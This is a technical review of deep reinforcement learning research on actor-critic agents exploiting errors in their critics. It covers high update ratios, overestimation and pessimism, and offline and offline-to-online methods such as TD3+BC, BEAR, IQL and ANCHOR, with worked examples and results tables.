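In *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier experiment and explained the result differently. A soft actor-critic agent collected 1,000 random steps in a task where a finger spins an object. It then made 25,000, 50,000 or 100,000 updates without any new data before normal training began. The more of these updates it made, the longer it took to start improving. Its value estimates grew enormously during the updates, even for the recorded actions. Overfitting should have made the estimates for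 those actions accurate, so Hussing and colleagues concluded that the critic was failing to fit even the data it had.

They suspect that overrated out-of-distribution actions in the targets start the growth, and that the optimiser's momentum, which carries the direction of past updates into later ones, amplifies it. When they penalised the actor for leaving the recorded actions, the estimates still grew, but much less. The agent was already using the lower of two critics' estimates, which was not enough to prevent the growth. The problem also appeared in ordinary training at 32 updates per step. On a humanoid running task, the estimates diverged at unpredictable times, sometimes long after the start.

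Their remedy changes the critic's last layer. A typical critic computes a list of features φ(s,a) and multiplies them by weights w. Hussing and colleagues first divide the features by their overall length:

Q̂(s,a) = w · φ(s,a)/‖φ(s,a)‖

The estimate can then never exceed the length of w, so an unfamiliar action can no longer get a huge value just by having huge features. This stopped the divergence in the 1,000-step experiment. On a benchmark of 15 tasks, the modified agent with 8 updates per step did about as well on average as a standard agent with resets and 32 updates per step. The modified agent did slightly worse with 32 updates, and resetting the actor recovered a good part of the loss. Divergence was therefore a major cause of the poor performance with many updates per step, but other problems remained.

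Later research has mostly looked for measurable causes within the networks, as *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes. One candidate is the share of "dormant" units, which barely respond to any input. In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared this share with growth in the critic's estimates over 612 training runs. They used unusually wide critics without normalisation and stopped a run when its critic's loss or estimates exploded.

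At 4 updates per step, the critic's value estimates exploded within 80,000 steps in 31 of 64 runs on Walker2d and 11 of 32 on Ant, although the runs on each task differed only in their random seed. Growth in the estimates up to step 15,000 correctly predicted which of two runs would explode sooner in 78% of comparisons on Walker2d and 98% on Ant, while the share of dormant units predicted this no better than chance. On HalfCheetah, critics with more than three quarters of their units dormant kept learning at 16 updates per step, and none exploded.

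These failures are less likely with ordinary networks. A critic of standard width kept its estimates bounded on Walker2d at 16 updates per step during a 40,000-step test. Layer normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, also helped. On Walker2d at 4 updates per step, estimates exploded in none of the 32 runs with it and 17 of the 32 matching runs without it. But the normalised critics produced a lower median return, so keeping the estimates bounded did not make them more useful for training the actor.

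Extra updates can also hurt performance when value estimates don't explode. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that going from one update every eight steps to one every four lowered performance in both versions of its algorithm. Each update can change the policy substantially, so with more frequent updates the agent collects fewer observations from each policy and the data changes faster. Even with the more frequent updates, the algorithm overestimated less than Double DQN.

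### Fine-tuning robots

The same loop occurs when robots first learn from demonstrations and then improve by practice. *OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that fine-tunes a flow policy while its critic keeps learning from the robot's attempts. For states in the replay buffer, the policy generates groups of possible actions, and the critic scores them. An update then makes actions that score above their group's average more likely. These updates don't require the robot to move, so the policy can optimise hard against the critic between attempts.

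In simulated manipulation tasks, the policy soon finished its successful attempts faster, but its success rate fluctuated on one task and stopped improving on another. Patil and colleagues think the policy was over-exploiting the critic. This could also result from the reward, which is −1 for every step until the task is complete. Suppose attempts end after 400 steps. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time in 200 steps has an average undiscounted return of −220. One that succeeds 80% of the time in 120 steps has a higher return, −176, despite its lower success rate.

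Patil and colleagues' comparison of different inputs is stronger evidence that the problem lies with the critic. On a task of fitting a square part onto a peg, the policy learned well when the critic received the simulator's exact state, whether the policy received the state or camera images. When the critic received images, training failed whichever input the policy received. The reward was the same throughout, so it alone cannot explain the failure. They suspect that critics learn less accurately from images and are therefore easier to exploit.

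Compared with the returns of 32 attempts at different stages of training, the critic's estimates swung between too high and too low. The remedy therefore compares actions with each other. Each of several critics calculates an action's advantage, which is how far its estimate lies above or below the average for its group. This cancels any error shared by the whole group. If all the critics' advantages for an action have the same sign, the update uses the one closest to zero. For example, advantages of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 count as 0.1. If one critic gives −0.1 instead, the action has no effect on the update.

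This stabilised training with images and reduced the early drop in success when practice began. A second remedy, which also trains the policy to imitate its own successful attempts, improved results when the critic received the exact state but was not enough with images. Patil and colleagues recommend these measures over slower learning, deliberately low estimates or a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Imitating successful attempts still keeps the policy near familiar actions, but the range of familiar actions grows as the robot succeeds in new ways.

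## Is overestimation itself what harms performance?

Many remedies for critic exploitation lower the critic's estimates, because researchers have usually blamed overestimation for the harm to performance. Fujimoto and colleagues gave the standard argument when they introduced TD3. The actor learns to favour overestimated actions, and bootstrapping then passes the error back to earlier steps. The actor avoids underestimated actions, so those errors spread much less. They therefore considered underestimation far preferable and designed TD3 to compute its targets from the lower of two critics' estimates, even though this can make the values too low.

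"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" tested each part of TD3 by removing it or by adding it to DDPG. The table gives the average return over ten runs. "Retuned DDPG" has TD3's network design and settings but none of its three main changes.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 with one critic's estimate in the target | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
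| TD3 with Double DQN's target | 10,307 | 2,156 | 3,117 | 1,092 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
| Retuned DDPG with the lower of two estimates | 6,470 | 1,134 | 3,979 | 3,819 |

When TD3 no longer used the lower of two value estimates, it lost about 80% of its return on Ant and over 40% on Hopper and Walker2d. On HalfCheetah its return rose by 260, but TD3's best scores there varied between runs with a standard deviation of 859, so this shows neither improvement nor harm. Adding the lower of two estimates to DDPG cut its HalfCheetah return by almost a quarter. The highest HalfCheetah score came from Double DQN's target, which barely reduced overestimation when Fujimoto and colleagues measured it. They took those measurements on Hopper and Walker2d, so the HalfCheetah critics may have overestimated less.

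Even the Ant result does not show that high values were the problem, because the experiment cannot separate the effect of lower values from the effect of changing which actions rank highest. The lower of two estimates falls furthest below their average where the critics disagree most, so using it favours actions on which they agree. Fujimoto and colleagues saw this as a second benefit, because it steers the policy towards states with more reliable estimates.

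### Uneven errors

An error shared by every action in a state doesn't change their ranking, so the harm comes from errors that favour worse actions, and these need not be overestimates. Suppose a robot can take one route that earns 10 points but incurs 6 points in penalties for hitting obstacles, or another that earns 3 points with no penalties. If the critic exaggerates the penalties by half, it estimates the first route's value at 1 instead of 4, and the robot takes the second route, which is worse.

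In *Handling Cost and Constraints with Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Markowitz, Silverberg and Collins (2023) think that something like this happens when a reward combines incentives and costs. They trained agents on 24 versions of Safety Gym, in which simulated robots navigate around obstacles. TD3 and soft actor-critic usually collected the incentives well only when they nearly ignored the costs. Agents did better with an algorithm whose actor makes actions more likely in proportion to their estimated advantage, instead of following the critic's gradient. But this algorithm differs from TD3 and soft actor-critic in several ways, so the comparison does not prove that uneven errors caused their poor results.

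### A small training error can hide a large value error

A critic's training loss reveals little about how accurate its values are. Write Δ(s,a) for the estimate minus the true value. The Bellman error, which is the estimate minus its expected target, is then

Bellman error = Δ(s,a) − γE[ Δ(s′,a′) ]

If every estimate is 1 too high and γ is 0.99, the Bellman error is only 0.01, because the target is also 0.99 too high. If each estimate is instead 1 too high or 1 too low at random, the average size of the Bellman error is 1. A uniform overestimate would have to reach 100 to produce a Bellman error that large.

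Missing data can completely hide errors in value estimates. Suppose all rewards are 0 and the dataset contains a single step from one state to another. With γ = 0.9, values of 9 for the first state and 10 for the second satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on this dataset, although both true values are 0.

Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in practice in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* They trained critics to evaluate a fixed expert policy, using data from increasingly noisy versions of it. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, adjusting both the estimate and the next-state value in its target. The other kept the target fixed during each update, as DDPG does. On the noisiest Humanoid data, the direct method had a much lower mean squared Bellman error than the fixed-target method (0.07 compared with 484), but its values were wrong by 63% of the average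 true value, compared with 10% for the fixed-target method. The fixed-target method gave more accurate values on every noisy dataset, across all five simulated bodies.

Bellman error was more useful for comparing critics trained with the same method on the expert's own data, where it correlated strongly with value error. However, these experiments tested the accuracy of the values, and a critic with less accurate values may still rank the actions in a state correctly.

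### When high estimates help

In online learning, an overestimate can help by making the agent try an action it would otherwise ignore. *Maxmin Q-learning* (Lan, Pan and colleagues, 2020) describes a small problem in which moving right ends the attempt with a reward of 0, and moving left leads to a state with eight further actions. All eight have the same average reward, with a lot of random noise. Maximisation bias makes the left-hand state look better than it is, so a biased agent goes there more often.

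When the average reward on the left was positive, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while Double Q-learning underestimated the value of the left-hand state and settled on a worse policy. When the average reward was negative, all the methods found the best policy, and Double Q-learning was the fastest. Whether overestimation helped therefore depended on whether the uncertain region was worth visiting.

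Maxmin Q-learning makes the bias adjustable. It keeps K tables of values, takes the lowest estimate for each action, and then picks the action for which this is highest. If m actions are equally good and the errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, the average bias in the target is

γε(1 − 2t), where t is the product of i/(i + 1/K) for i = 1 to m

For the eight actions on the left, the bias is 0.78γε with one table, 0.40γε with two, 0.13γε with three, −0.06γε with four and −0.44γε with eight. These figures are for a fixed ε, but in practice the tables share the data, so each table's errors grow as K increases.

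Random variation in the estimates can also harm performance, whatever their average bias. Lan and colleagues added noise to the rewards in Mountain Car, a task in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. With more noise, both ordinary and Double Q-learning became much less stable than Maxmin Q-learning, although Double Q-learning does not have ordinary Q-learning's upward bias.

### Pessimism can prevent exploration

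An agent that never tries an action cannot discover that its estimate is too low, so avoiding underestimated actions has a drawback, although the standard argument treats it as an advantage. Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, call this problem "pessimistic underexploration". Suppose two critics both value a 40 cm push at 0.81, but one values an 80 cm push at 0.6 and the other at 1. An actor that uses the lower estimates prefers the 40 cm push. As it becomes more certain of that choice, its actions vary less, and it becomes less likely to try the 80 cm push, which would succeed.

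Their algorithm, Optimistic Actor-Critic, still trains its actor and critics on low estimates, but explores using a high one:

upper estimate = average of the two critics + β · (half the gap between them)

With β = 4.66, one of the values found by tuning, the 80 cm push has an upper estimate of 1.73, well above that of the 40 cm push. The algorithm shifts its exploratory actions towards higher upper estimates, up to a fixed KL divergence from the actor's policy.

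On a Humanoid task with four updates per step, Optimistic Actor-Critic reached an average return of 5,033 (90% interval ±147), compared with 4,586 (±117) for soft actor-critic. Exploring with the lower estimate instead reduced the return on Humanoid but made little or no difference on the other tasks. There is little direct evidence for the proposed mechanism. Ciosek and colleagues plotted the critic's estimates in six random states from training on Ant, and identified one in which the policy had narrowed around a false peak.

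*Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) describes a later attempt to balance the two risks. The algorithm, USAC, lets users adjust the degree of pessimism or optimism in training the actor or the critic, but none of this helps an offline learner.

### Pessimism compared with better-behaved networks

Methods other than pessimism can also reduce overestimation. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) compared pessimism with general techniques for training neural networks. It tested three forms of critic pessimism, three forms of network regularisation, and three ways of preserving a network's ability to learn. Each agent used one method or none from each group, which gave 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 versions of soft actor-critic. Half of the 14 tasks came from the DeepMind Control Suite and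 mostly involved walking and running. The other half came from MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. Each version ran with ten random seeds at both 2 and 16 updates per environment step.

Leaving out critic pessimism generally improved performance, especially when the agent used another kind of regularisation. Layer normalisation reduced overestimation more than the methods designed for that purpose, and so did spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a network layer can amplify changes in its input. However, one form of pessimism, which adjusts its strength according to the agent's recent rewards, did well on the DeepMind tasks.

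No regularisation method was best on every task. Layer normalisation was essential for two difficult tasks with a simulated dog, but did very poorly on MetaWorld, where spectral normalisation worked better. With 16 updates per step, periodically resetting the networks was the most reliable method across the two benchmarks. In a small test with camera images and three seeds per task, layer normalisation raised the score on Hopper from 75 to 116 but lowered it on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, from 173 to 88.

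Overestimation still had the strongest correlation with poor returns on both benchmarks, apart from the dog tasks. This does not show that it caused them, because a critic that fits its data badly may produce both large overestimates and misleading slopes, and a better network could reduce both. On most MetaWorld tasks, the successful runs formed two groups, one with overestimates and the other with underestimates of similar size, so a positive bias was no worse there than a negative one.

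### Can a policy make too little use of its critic?

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, argue that many offline policies fail to use what their critics have learned. An offline policy can do badly because its critic is inaccurate, because policy extraction makes poor use of the critic, or because the policy chooses badly in unfamiliar states. To compare the first two causes, they trained critics without an actor's influence and separately varied the amounts of data for the critic and the policy. The comparison covered eight environments and 15,488 training runs.

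They extracted policies from the same critics in three ways. Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) imitates the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(αÂ), where Â is its estimated advantage and a larger α puts more emphasis on the actions with the highest estimates. DDPG+BC follows the critic's gradient towards actions with higher estimated value, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. Best-of-N samples N actions from a policy trained by imitation and takes the one the critic rates highest. The table gives scores averaged over all combinations of data sizes, using critics trained with IQL. ExORL is a collection of datasets from policies that explored without a task.

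| Task | AWR | DDPG+BC | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExORL walker | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| ExORL cheetah | 71 | 101 | 77 |
| Kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Hopper | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Large maze | 12 | 17 | 24 |

On the ExORL walker task, DDPG+BC scored almost twice as high as AWR with the same critics. It matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 combinations of task and critic-training method, counting scores within 5% of the best as equal. On the large maze task with a single fixed goal, how the critic was trained mattered more than how the policy was extracted.

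In a version of the maze with many possible goals, AWR improved mainly with more policy data, whatever the value of α. DDPG+BC did the same under a strong penalty, but under a weak one it improved mainly with more critic data. A better critic therefore helps only if the extraction method lets it influence the policy.

AWR makes limited use of a critic partly because it can only imitate recorded actions. Its actions stay within the range of the recorded ones, even if the critic correctly predicts that a slightly longer movement would be better. Raising α does not remove this limit and can let a few examples dominate training, since an action with weight e¹⁰ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with weight e². On a small maze dataset, a high α caused severe overfitting.

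### Unfamiliar states

Park and colleagues studied choices in unfamiliar states by letting offline policies continue training with new experience. They measured how far each policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data from the same source, and the states the policy itself visited. In many environments, only the errors in the visited states fell. These errors also predicted the return best. The policies seemed to have already learned about as much as they could in familiar states, and did badly because they reached unfamiliar ones.

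Distance from an expert is an imperfect measure, since several different actions may be equally good. It also does not show whether the critic or the policy is at fault in an unfamiliar state. A separate test suggests that the critic often still had useful information there. Park and colleagues froze it and adjusted each action during testing:

a ← a + β∇ₐQ̂(s,a)

This extra step towards higher predicted value improved performance on many tasks, often by a large margin. Data from noisier versions of an expert policy also tended to produce better policies than data closer to the expert's own behaviour. The noisy actions were worse, but they led to a wider range of states.

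### Why the same advice can help or cause a collapse

The benefits that Park and colleagues found are compatible with the collapses under strong optimisation. For each combination of data sizes, they chose the extraction strength that gave the highest return. Their main comparison therefore shows how well each method performs when tuned, but not how badly it fails when optimisation is too strong. Choi and colleagues reported every strength they tried, including those at which TD3+BC collapsed.

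Choi and colleagues also compared imitation with following the critic's gradient, using IQL critics. On expert data for Hopper and HalfCheetah, at a total weight of 1.5, a single AWR actor kept a high return, while an actor that followed the critic's gradient failed. The same nominal weight can move the two kinds of policy by different amounts, so the comparison did not hold optimisation pressure equal. But it shows that the freedom that makes DDPG+BC effective on some datasets can be harmful on others.

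The difference probably depends on what the data cover. DDPG+BC had its largest advantage on the ExORL datasets, which contain ten million steps of varied behaviour. With data that varied, a policy benefits from using its critic more. Expert data contain few poor actions, so the critic has little evidence about what happens when the actor moves away from the expert, and it makes more errors that the actor can exploit.

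TD3+BC makes this trade-off harder because the actor that controls the robot also supplies the critic's targets. In a further test of the four-actor method, the first actor, which supplies the targets, stayed closer to the recorded actions than TD3+BC's actor did, while the last actor moved further away. The critic could therefore learn from fairly familiar actions even though the final policy was less cautious. Choi and colleagues measured only the distances between actions, so they don't know whether this made the critic more accurate.

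## Does keeping the policy close to its data prevent the exploitation?

A critic is usually most accurate for actions like those in its training data, so the most common remedy for exploitation keeps the policy near those actions. In the puck task, where the data contain pushes of 10 to 40 cm, a policy limited to that range can reach the mark with two 40 cm pushes and earn 0.9. It can't make the single 80 cm push that earns 1, but it also can't make longer pushes, which earn nothing even though the critic's estimates keep rising.

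More data of the same kind does not remove the need to keep the policy close to its data. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained soft actor-critic on expert data from HalfCheetah. The policy's returns were negative while its critic predicted very large positive ones, and a bigger dataset did not help.

A critic's errors can lead the policy to choose poor actions, and they can enter the critic's own training targets when the actor supplies an unfamiliar next action. Familiar actions can also lead to unfamiliar states, or have high value estimates based on a few lucky outcomes in the data. None of the methods below addresses all of these problems.

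### The best policy under a KL penalty

Recall the objective that subtracts a KL penalty for leaving a reference policy π̂, often a model of the behaviour policy:

E[ Q̂(s,a) ] − β · KL(π‖π̂), with a drawn from π.

Its solution is proportional to π̂ · exp(Q̂/β). To see why, call this policy π* and divide by a factor Z so that the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(a|s) = π̂(a|s) · exp( Q̂(s,a)/β ) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(Q̂/β) under π̂.

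Taking logarithms gives Q̂ = β(log π* − log π̂ + log Z). If we substitute this into the objective, the terms in π̂ cancel and leave

β log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

As β shrinks, the solution concentrates on the action with the highest estimate among those the reference policy π̂ might take. An action with zero probability under π̂ keeps zero probability, but a rare one can become the most likely choice. Suppose the reference policy takes a disastrous action once in 10,000 decisions, and the critic's estimate for it is 1 higher than for every other action. With β = 0.2, the new policy takes it 1.5% of the time. With β = 0.1, it takes it 69% of the time. The disastrous action becomes more likely than all the others combined when its lead in the estimates exceeds about β log(1/p),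 where p is its probability under the reference policy.

### Small steps and trust regions

Another approach limits how much the policy changes at each update. Kakade and Langford's algorithm, conservative policy iteration, mixes a small share α of a proposed new policy into the current one, and chooses α using their lower limit on the change in return. A slightly looser version of that limit is highest at

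α = (1−γ)𝔸 / 4γm

and guarantees a gain of at least 𝔸²/8γm, with returns again multiplied by 1−γ. As before, 𝔸 is the proposed policy's average advantage and m is its largest gain or loss in any single state. If 𝔸 is a fifth of m and γ is 0.99, the proposed policy should make about one decision in 2,000. The algorithm then collects new data and repeats the process until no proposal has a clearly positive average advantage. Trust-region policy optimisation, an online method from 2015, adapts the idea to neural networks by limiting the KL divergence between each policy and the next.

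The guarantee requires accurate average advantages for the current policy, and therefore fresh data after each step. An offline learner collects no new data, so many small steps can move its policy far from the dataset without any correction. In the tests on expert data where a single advantage-weighted actor did well, Choi and colleagues also added more actors, each anchored to the one before, and the last actor's return collapsed.

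Measuring the distance from a fixed policy gives a different guarantee. Cho, Im and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, consider a policy whose average KL divergence from a pretrained policy is at most δ. They show that the critic's average error where the new policy goes can exceed its average error where the pretrained policy goes by at most

2 · Q_max · C · √(δ/2)

Here Q_max is the largest magnitude a value can have, and C measures how strongly a change in the policy changes the situations it reaches. The bound always holds with C = 2/(1−γ), but this is 200 when γ = 0.99. Keeping the extra error below a tenth of Q_max would then require a δ of about one ten-millionth. The bound is useful only in tasks where small changes in behaviour have much milder consequences than C = 200 implies, and only if the critic was accurate for the pretrained policy.

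### Sampling from a model of the data

"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" (Fujimoto et al.) introduced batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), which trains a generative model to propose actions like those recorded in similar states. BCQ draws n proposals, and a second network adjusts each by at most Φ to raise its estimated value. BCQ then takes the adjusted action that the critic rates highest. It imitates the data when n = 1 and Φ = 0, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as n and Φ increase.

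BCQ chooses the next action in the critic's target in the same way, so it restricts the actions used for bootstrapping as well as those the robot carries out. Fujimoto and colleagues studied a simpler version that stores values in a table and considers only recorded actions. They proved that if every action has a predictable result and the data consist of complete trajectories, this version finds the best policy that stays within the data. From any recorded state, that policy is at least as good as the behaviour policy. When results vary, a single record is not enough to determine an action's value, and the learner may choose an action whose recorded result was good only by chance.

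In simulated control tasks, BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on four kinds of data with one set of hyperparameters. On data from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time and noisily the rest, BCQ did far better than the expert's noisy behaviour. Plain imitation beat BCQ only on clean expert data.

BCQ can still exploit errors if the generative model produces an unusual action, which becomes more likely as n grows, or if an adjustment moves an action away from the data. The algorithm by Ghasemipour and colleagues leaves out the adjustments. It scored 91.0 to BCQ's 25.5 on a small maze, but 27.9 to BCQ's 43.8 on a task of turning a pen in a robot hand. These scores use the best setting for each method, and BCQ's maze results varied widely, so they do not show whether the adjustments are worth the risk.

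### Limiting which actions, but not how often

If the behaviour policy acts at random, a policy that has to match its probabilities will act almost at random too, even when the best action is clear from the data. A policy that always takes an action the behaviour policy takes one time in 20 has a KL divergence of log 20, or 3.0, from the behaviour policy, although the data may contain thousands of examples of that action. Kumar and colleagues therefore proposed restricting the learned policy to the behaviour policy's support, meaning the actions that the behaviour policy takes with probability at least ε. The learned policy can take any of these actions with any probability.

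They proved a bound that shows what is at stake in choosing ε. The average shortfall from the optimal return is at most

γ/(1−γ)² · [ D·e + κ(1−γ)/γ ]

where D measures how far the permitted policies can stray from the recorded states, e is the average Bellman error for the worst permitted policy in those states, and κ is the loss from excluding better actions. A lower ε permits more actions, which raises D and reduces κ. The factor in front is 9,900 when γ = 0.99, so the formula explains the trade-off but does not predict the size of the shortfall.

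Their algorithm, BEAR, approximates the support restriction with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two policies computed from samples of their actions. With only a few samples from each policy, MMD depends little on how often each action is taken, as long as the two policies' actions cover a similar range. Four or five samples worked slightly better than ten.

BEAR clearly outperformed BCQ on data from partly trained policies, where BCQ mostly reproduced the recorded behaviour. BEAR also learned from random data, which BCQ could not do. Plain TD3, which has no restriction, often did well on random data too. This is expected if the danger comes from unfamiliar actions, since random data contain every kind of action. On near-optimal data TD3 failed, while BEAR matched the policy that collected the data. Replacing BEAR's MMD restriction with a KL restriction lowered the average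 return on medium-quality data for Hopper and Walker2d, even after careful tuning.

BEAR's performance still sometimes declined during long training runs. A support restriction permits an action that appears only a few times in the data, so the policy can exploit noise in that action's estimate. BEAR's distance measure, MMD, remains in use. For instance, *Moment Matching Q-Learning* (Liang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) uses it to keep a generative policy near the data while the actor also maximises the critic's estimate.

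### Adding an imitation term

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argued that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one measure of distance over another, and chose a very simple one. Their algorithm, TD3+BC, subtracts the squared distance from the recorded action in TD3's actor objective:

maximise E[ λQ̂(s,π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ], over recorded states s and actions a.

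This and rescaling the inputs were the only changes to TD3. The resulting algorithm matched more complicated methods on D4RL in less than half the running time. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes it as a standard baseline for later work.

In the earlier example, the true value is a − a² and the estimate is a − 0.25a². If the actor is kept close to recorded actions that average 0.05, it settles at a = (λ + 0.1)/(2 + 0.5λ).

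| λ | Action | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.13 | −0.15 |
| 20 | 1.68 | −1.13 |

The best action is 0.5, so λ = 1 is almost ideal here. But the critic's errors are the same in every row, and the recorded data gives no basis for choosing λ = 1 over λ = 5. TD3+BC's actor also supplies the next action in the critic's targets, so a well-chosen λ protects both the policy and the targets from the critic's errors, while too large a λ exposes both.

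The penalty can itself push the policy away from the data. Choi and colleagues point out that the penalty, averaged over the recorded actions in a state, equals the squared distance between the policy's action and the mean recorded action, plus a constant. If half the recorded actions steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the penalty is lowest for driving straight into it.

Fujimoto and Gu also found that policies trained offline performed inconsistently from one episode to the next. TD3 policies trained online performed about equally well in each of ten test episodes, but with every offline method they examined, including TD3+BC, the worst episode could be far below the average. TD3+BC's policy always chooses the same action in the same state, so random choices cannot explain this. Fujimoto and Gu suspect that the policies reach states that the data do not cover, where there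 are no recorded actions to stay close to.

### Training the critic without unseen actions

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021), keeps the actor out of the critic's targets by learning a separate value V̂(s) for each state and using the target y = r + γV̂(s′). To fit V̂, it looks only at recorded actions and minimises

|τ − 1(u<0)| · u², with u = Q̂(s,a) − V̂(s)

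The term 1(u<0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, errors in both directions count equally and V̂ is the average estimated value of the recorded actions. A higher τ gives more weight to errors where V̂ is below an action's estimate than to errors where it is above, which moves V̂ towards the highest estimate among the recorded actions. Suppose nine recorded actions in a state have an estimate of 0 and one has an estimate of 1. Then V̂ is 0.10 at τ = 0.5, 0.21 at τ = 0.7, 0.50 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99.

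If the estimate of 1 is an error, a high τ passes most of it on to earlier states, so maximisation bias can persist among recorded actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes τ = 0.7 as a compromise between using the best recorded actions and guarding against noise.

A policy can then learn from the critic by advantage-weighted regression. The weights in this method, from *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (2019), follow from the KL-penalised solution π*. Fitting a policy network π to π* means maximising the average of log π(a|s) over actions drawn from π*. Since π* is the behaviour policy times exp(Q̂/β)/Z, we can average over recorded actions instead and give each a weight:

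maximise E[ exp( Â(s,a)/β ) · log π(a|s) ], over recorded states and actions.

Using the advantage in place of Q̂ multiplies all the weights in a state by the same amount, so the optimal action probabilities in that state stay the same. The learner doesn't need an explicit model of the behaviour policy, because the data are samples from it. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) explains that the critic in the original algorithm estimated the returns of the policies that collected the data, so it did not need to evaluate unseen actions.

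Together, IQL and advantage-weighted regression keep unseen actions out of training. The trained policy may still choose unseen actions, for example by averaging two very different recorded actions, and it can reach unfamiliar states. Both methods are needed for this protection because training does not correct an IQL critic's estimates for unseen actions, and an actor that follows the critic's gradient can exploit the errors. This is probably why such an actor failed in Choi and colleagues' tests on expert data.

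### A collapse when fine-tuning begins

Cho and colleagues studied policies trained offline and then online for 400,000 steps, with no access to the original data during the online phase. They used six simulated tasks. In two, a four-legged robot moves through a large maze; in two, a robot arm operates kitchen appliances; and in two, a robot hand manipulates a door or a pen. They started from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline method that lowers the estimated values of the policy's own actions relative to those of recorded actions.

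When practice began, success often fell sharply. Mixing the old data into training usually prevented this, but the aim was to manage without them. Cho and colleagues first tried several changes to how the critic learns:

- Changing the number of critic updates per step did not reliably prevent the collapse.
- Cal-QL, which limits how far CQL can lower its estimates, helped in the two mazes at some settings but was inconsistent elsewhere.
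- A penalty for departing from the pretrained critic slowed the critic's changes, but success still collapsed.

Collecting more experience before the first update, different learning rates and layer normalisation were not reliable either. Their own method, ANCHOR, instead penalises the actor for its KL divergence from the pretrained policy π_off:

maximise E[ Q̂(s,a) ] − βₜ · KL(π‖π_off)

The weight βₜ decreases linearly to zero over the first 40,000 to 160,000 steps, depending on the task. The critic has a small CQL penalty on the kitchen tasks and none on the other four.

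The table gives averages over the six tasks, with five runs per task. The early drop is the number of percentage points between the initial success rate and the lowest success rate in the first 100,000 steps. Warm-start RL first collects data with the pretrained policy and then trains normally. Policy-only fine-tuning discards the pretrained critic and trains a new one.

| Method | Initial success (%) | Early drop | Final success (%) |
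|---|---|---|---|
| ANCHOR | 45.7 | 11.7 | 95.7 |
| Warm-start RL | 45.0 | 36.7 | 84.2 |
| Policy-only fine-tuning | 48.8 | 47.3 | 79.2 |
| Cal-QL | 44.3 | 34.5 | 69.2 |
| CQL | 41.3 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| IQL | 27.8 | 23.7 | 18.5 |

The benefit was greatest in the kitchen, where success on one task dropped by 6 points with ANCHOR, compared with 68 with warm-start RL and 70 with CQL. On the door task, success reached zero at some point with every method, including ANCHOR, which started at 26%. IQL's drop looks moderate only because its success rate was low to begin with.

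Some of ANCHOR's losses came later. Its largest drop averaged 16.7 points over all 400,000 steps. On the second kitchen task, the drop was 22 points over the full run, compared with 3 in the first 100,000 steps. The anchor on that task disappears after 160,000 steps, so relaxing it may have delayed part of the collapse. However, the 22-point drop has a standard error of 11, and the policies recovered to an average success rate of 81%.

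Cho and colleagues chose ANCHOR's settings separately for each task from those that performed best, which favours it in the comparison. But ANCHOR still reduced the collapse when they moderately changed the anchor's strength and duration, on all three tasks where they tried this. The most direct evidence is a separate test on the second kitchen task, which compared two versions that differed only in whether the actor was anchored. The early drop was 57 points without the anchor and 3 points with it.

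These results do not prove that the anchor works by preventing exploitation of the critic. Cho and colleagues looked for states where the current critic rated the new policy's action above the pretrained policy's, but the critic at the end of training rated it below. The share of such states did not reliably predict a collapse. The final critic may also be wrong, so this is weak evidence against exploitation. The anchor could also help by stopping the actor from losing useful behaviour while it trains on a small amount of new data.

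### How close is close enough?

Staying close to the reference policy hurts performance when that policy is poor. In their analysis, Cho and colleagues count against every anchored step the full difference in return between the pretrained policy and the best one, plus an amount that grows with the permitted KL divergence. In practice, the anchor had less effect on the early drop when the pretrained policy started with a low success rate. For two further tasks with almost no initial success, they turned the anchor off. Performance then improved on one, but no method made progress on the other. In a still larger maze, ANCHOR ended below its initial success rate, although the anchor lasted throughout practice.

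An imitation penalty that never relaxes can also hold back a good policy. On the first kitchen task, final success with a strong penalty was 57% when its weight stayed fixed and 99% when the weight fell to zero. The right strength also differs between tasks. When the penalty relaxed, raising its initial weight from 1 to 10 reduced the early drop from 69 points to 11 in the kitchen and from 62 to 15 on the pen task. In one maze, the same change increased the drop from 23 points to 31 and lowered final success from 94% to 85%. In Choi and colleagues' sweep, TD3+BC also worked well only within a limited range of weights.

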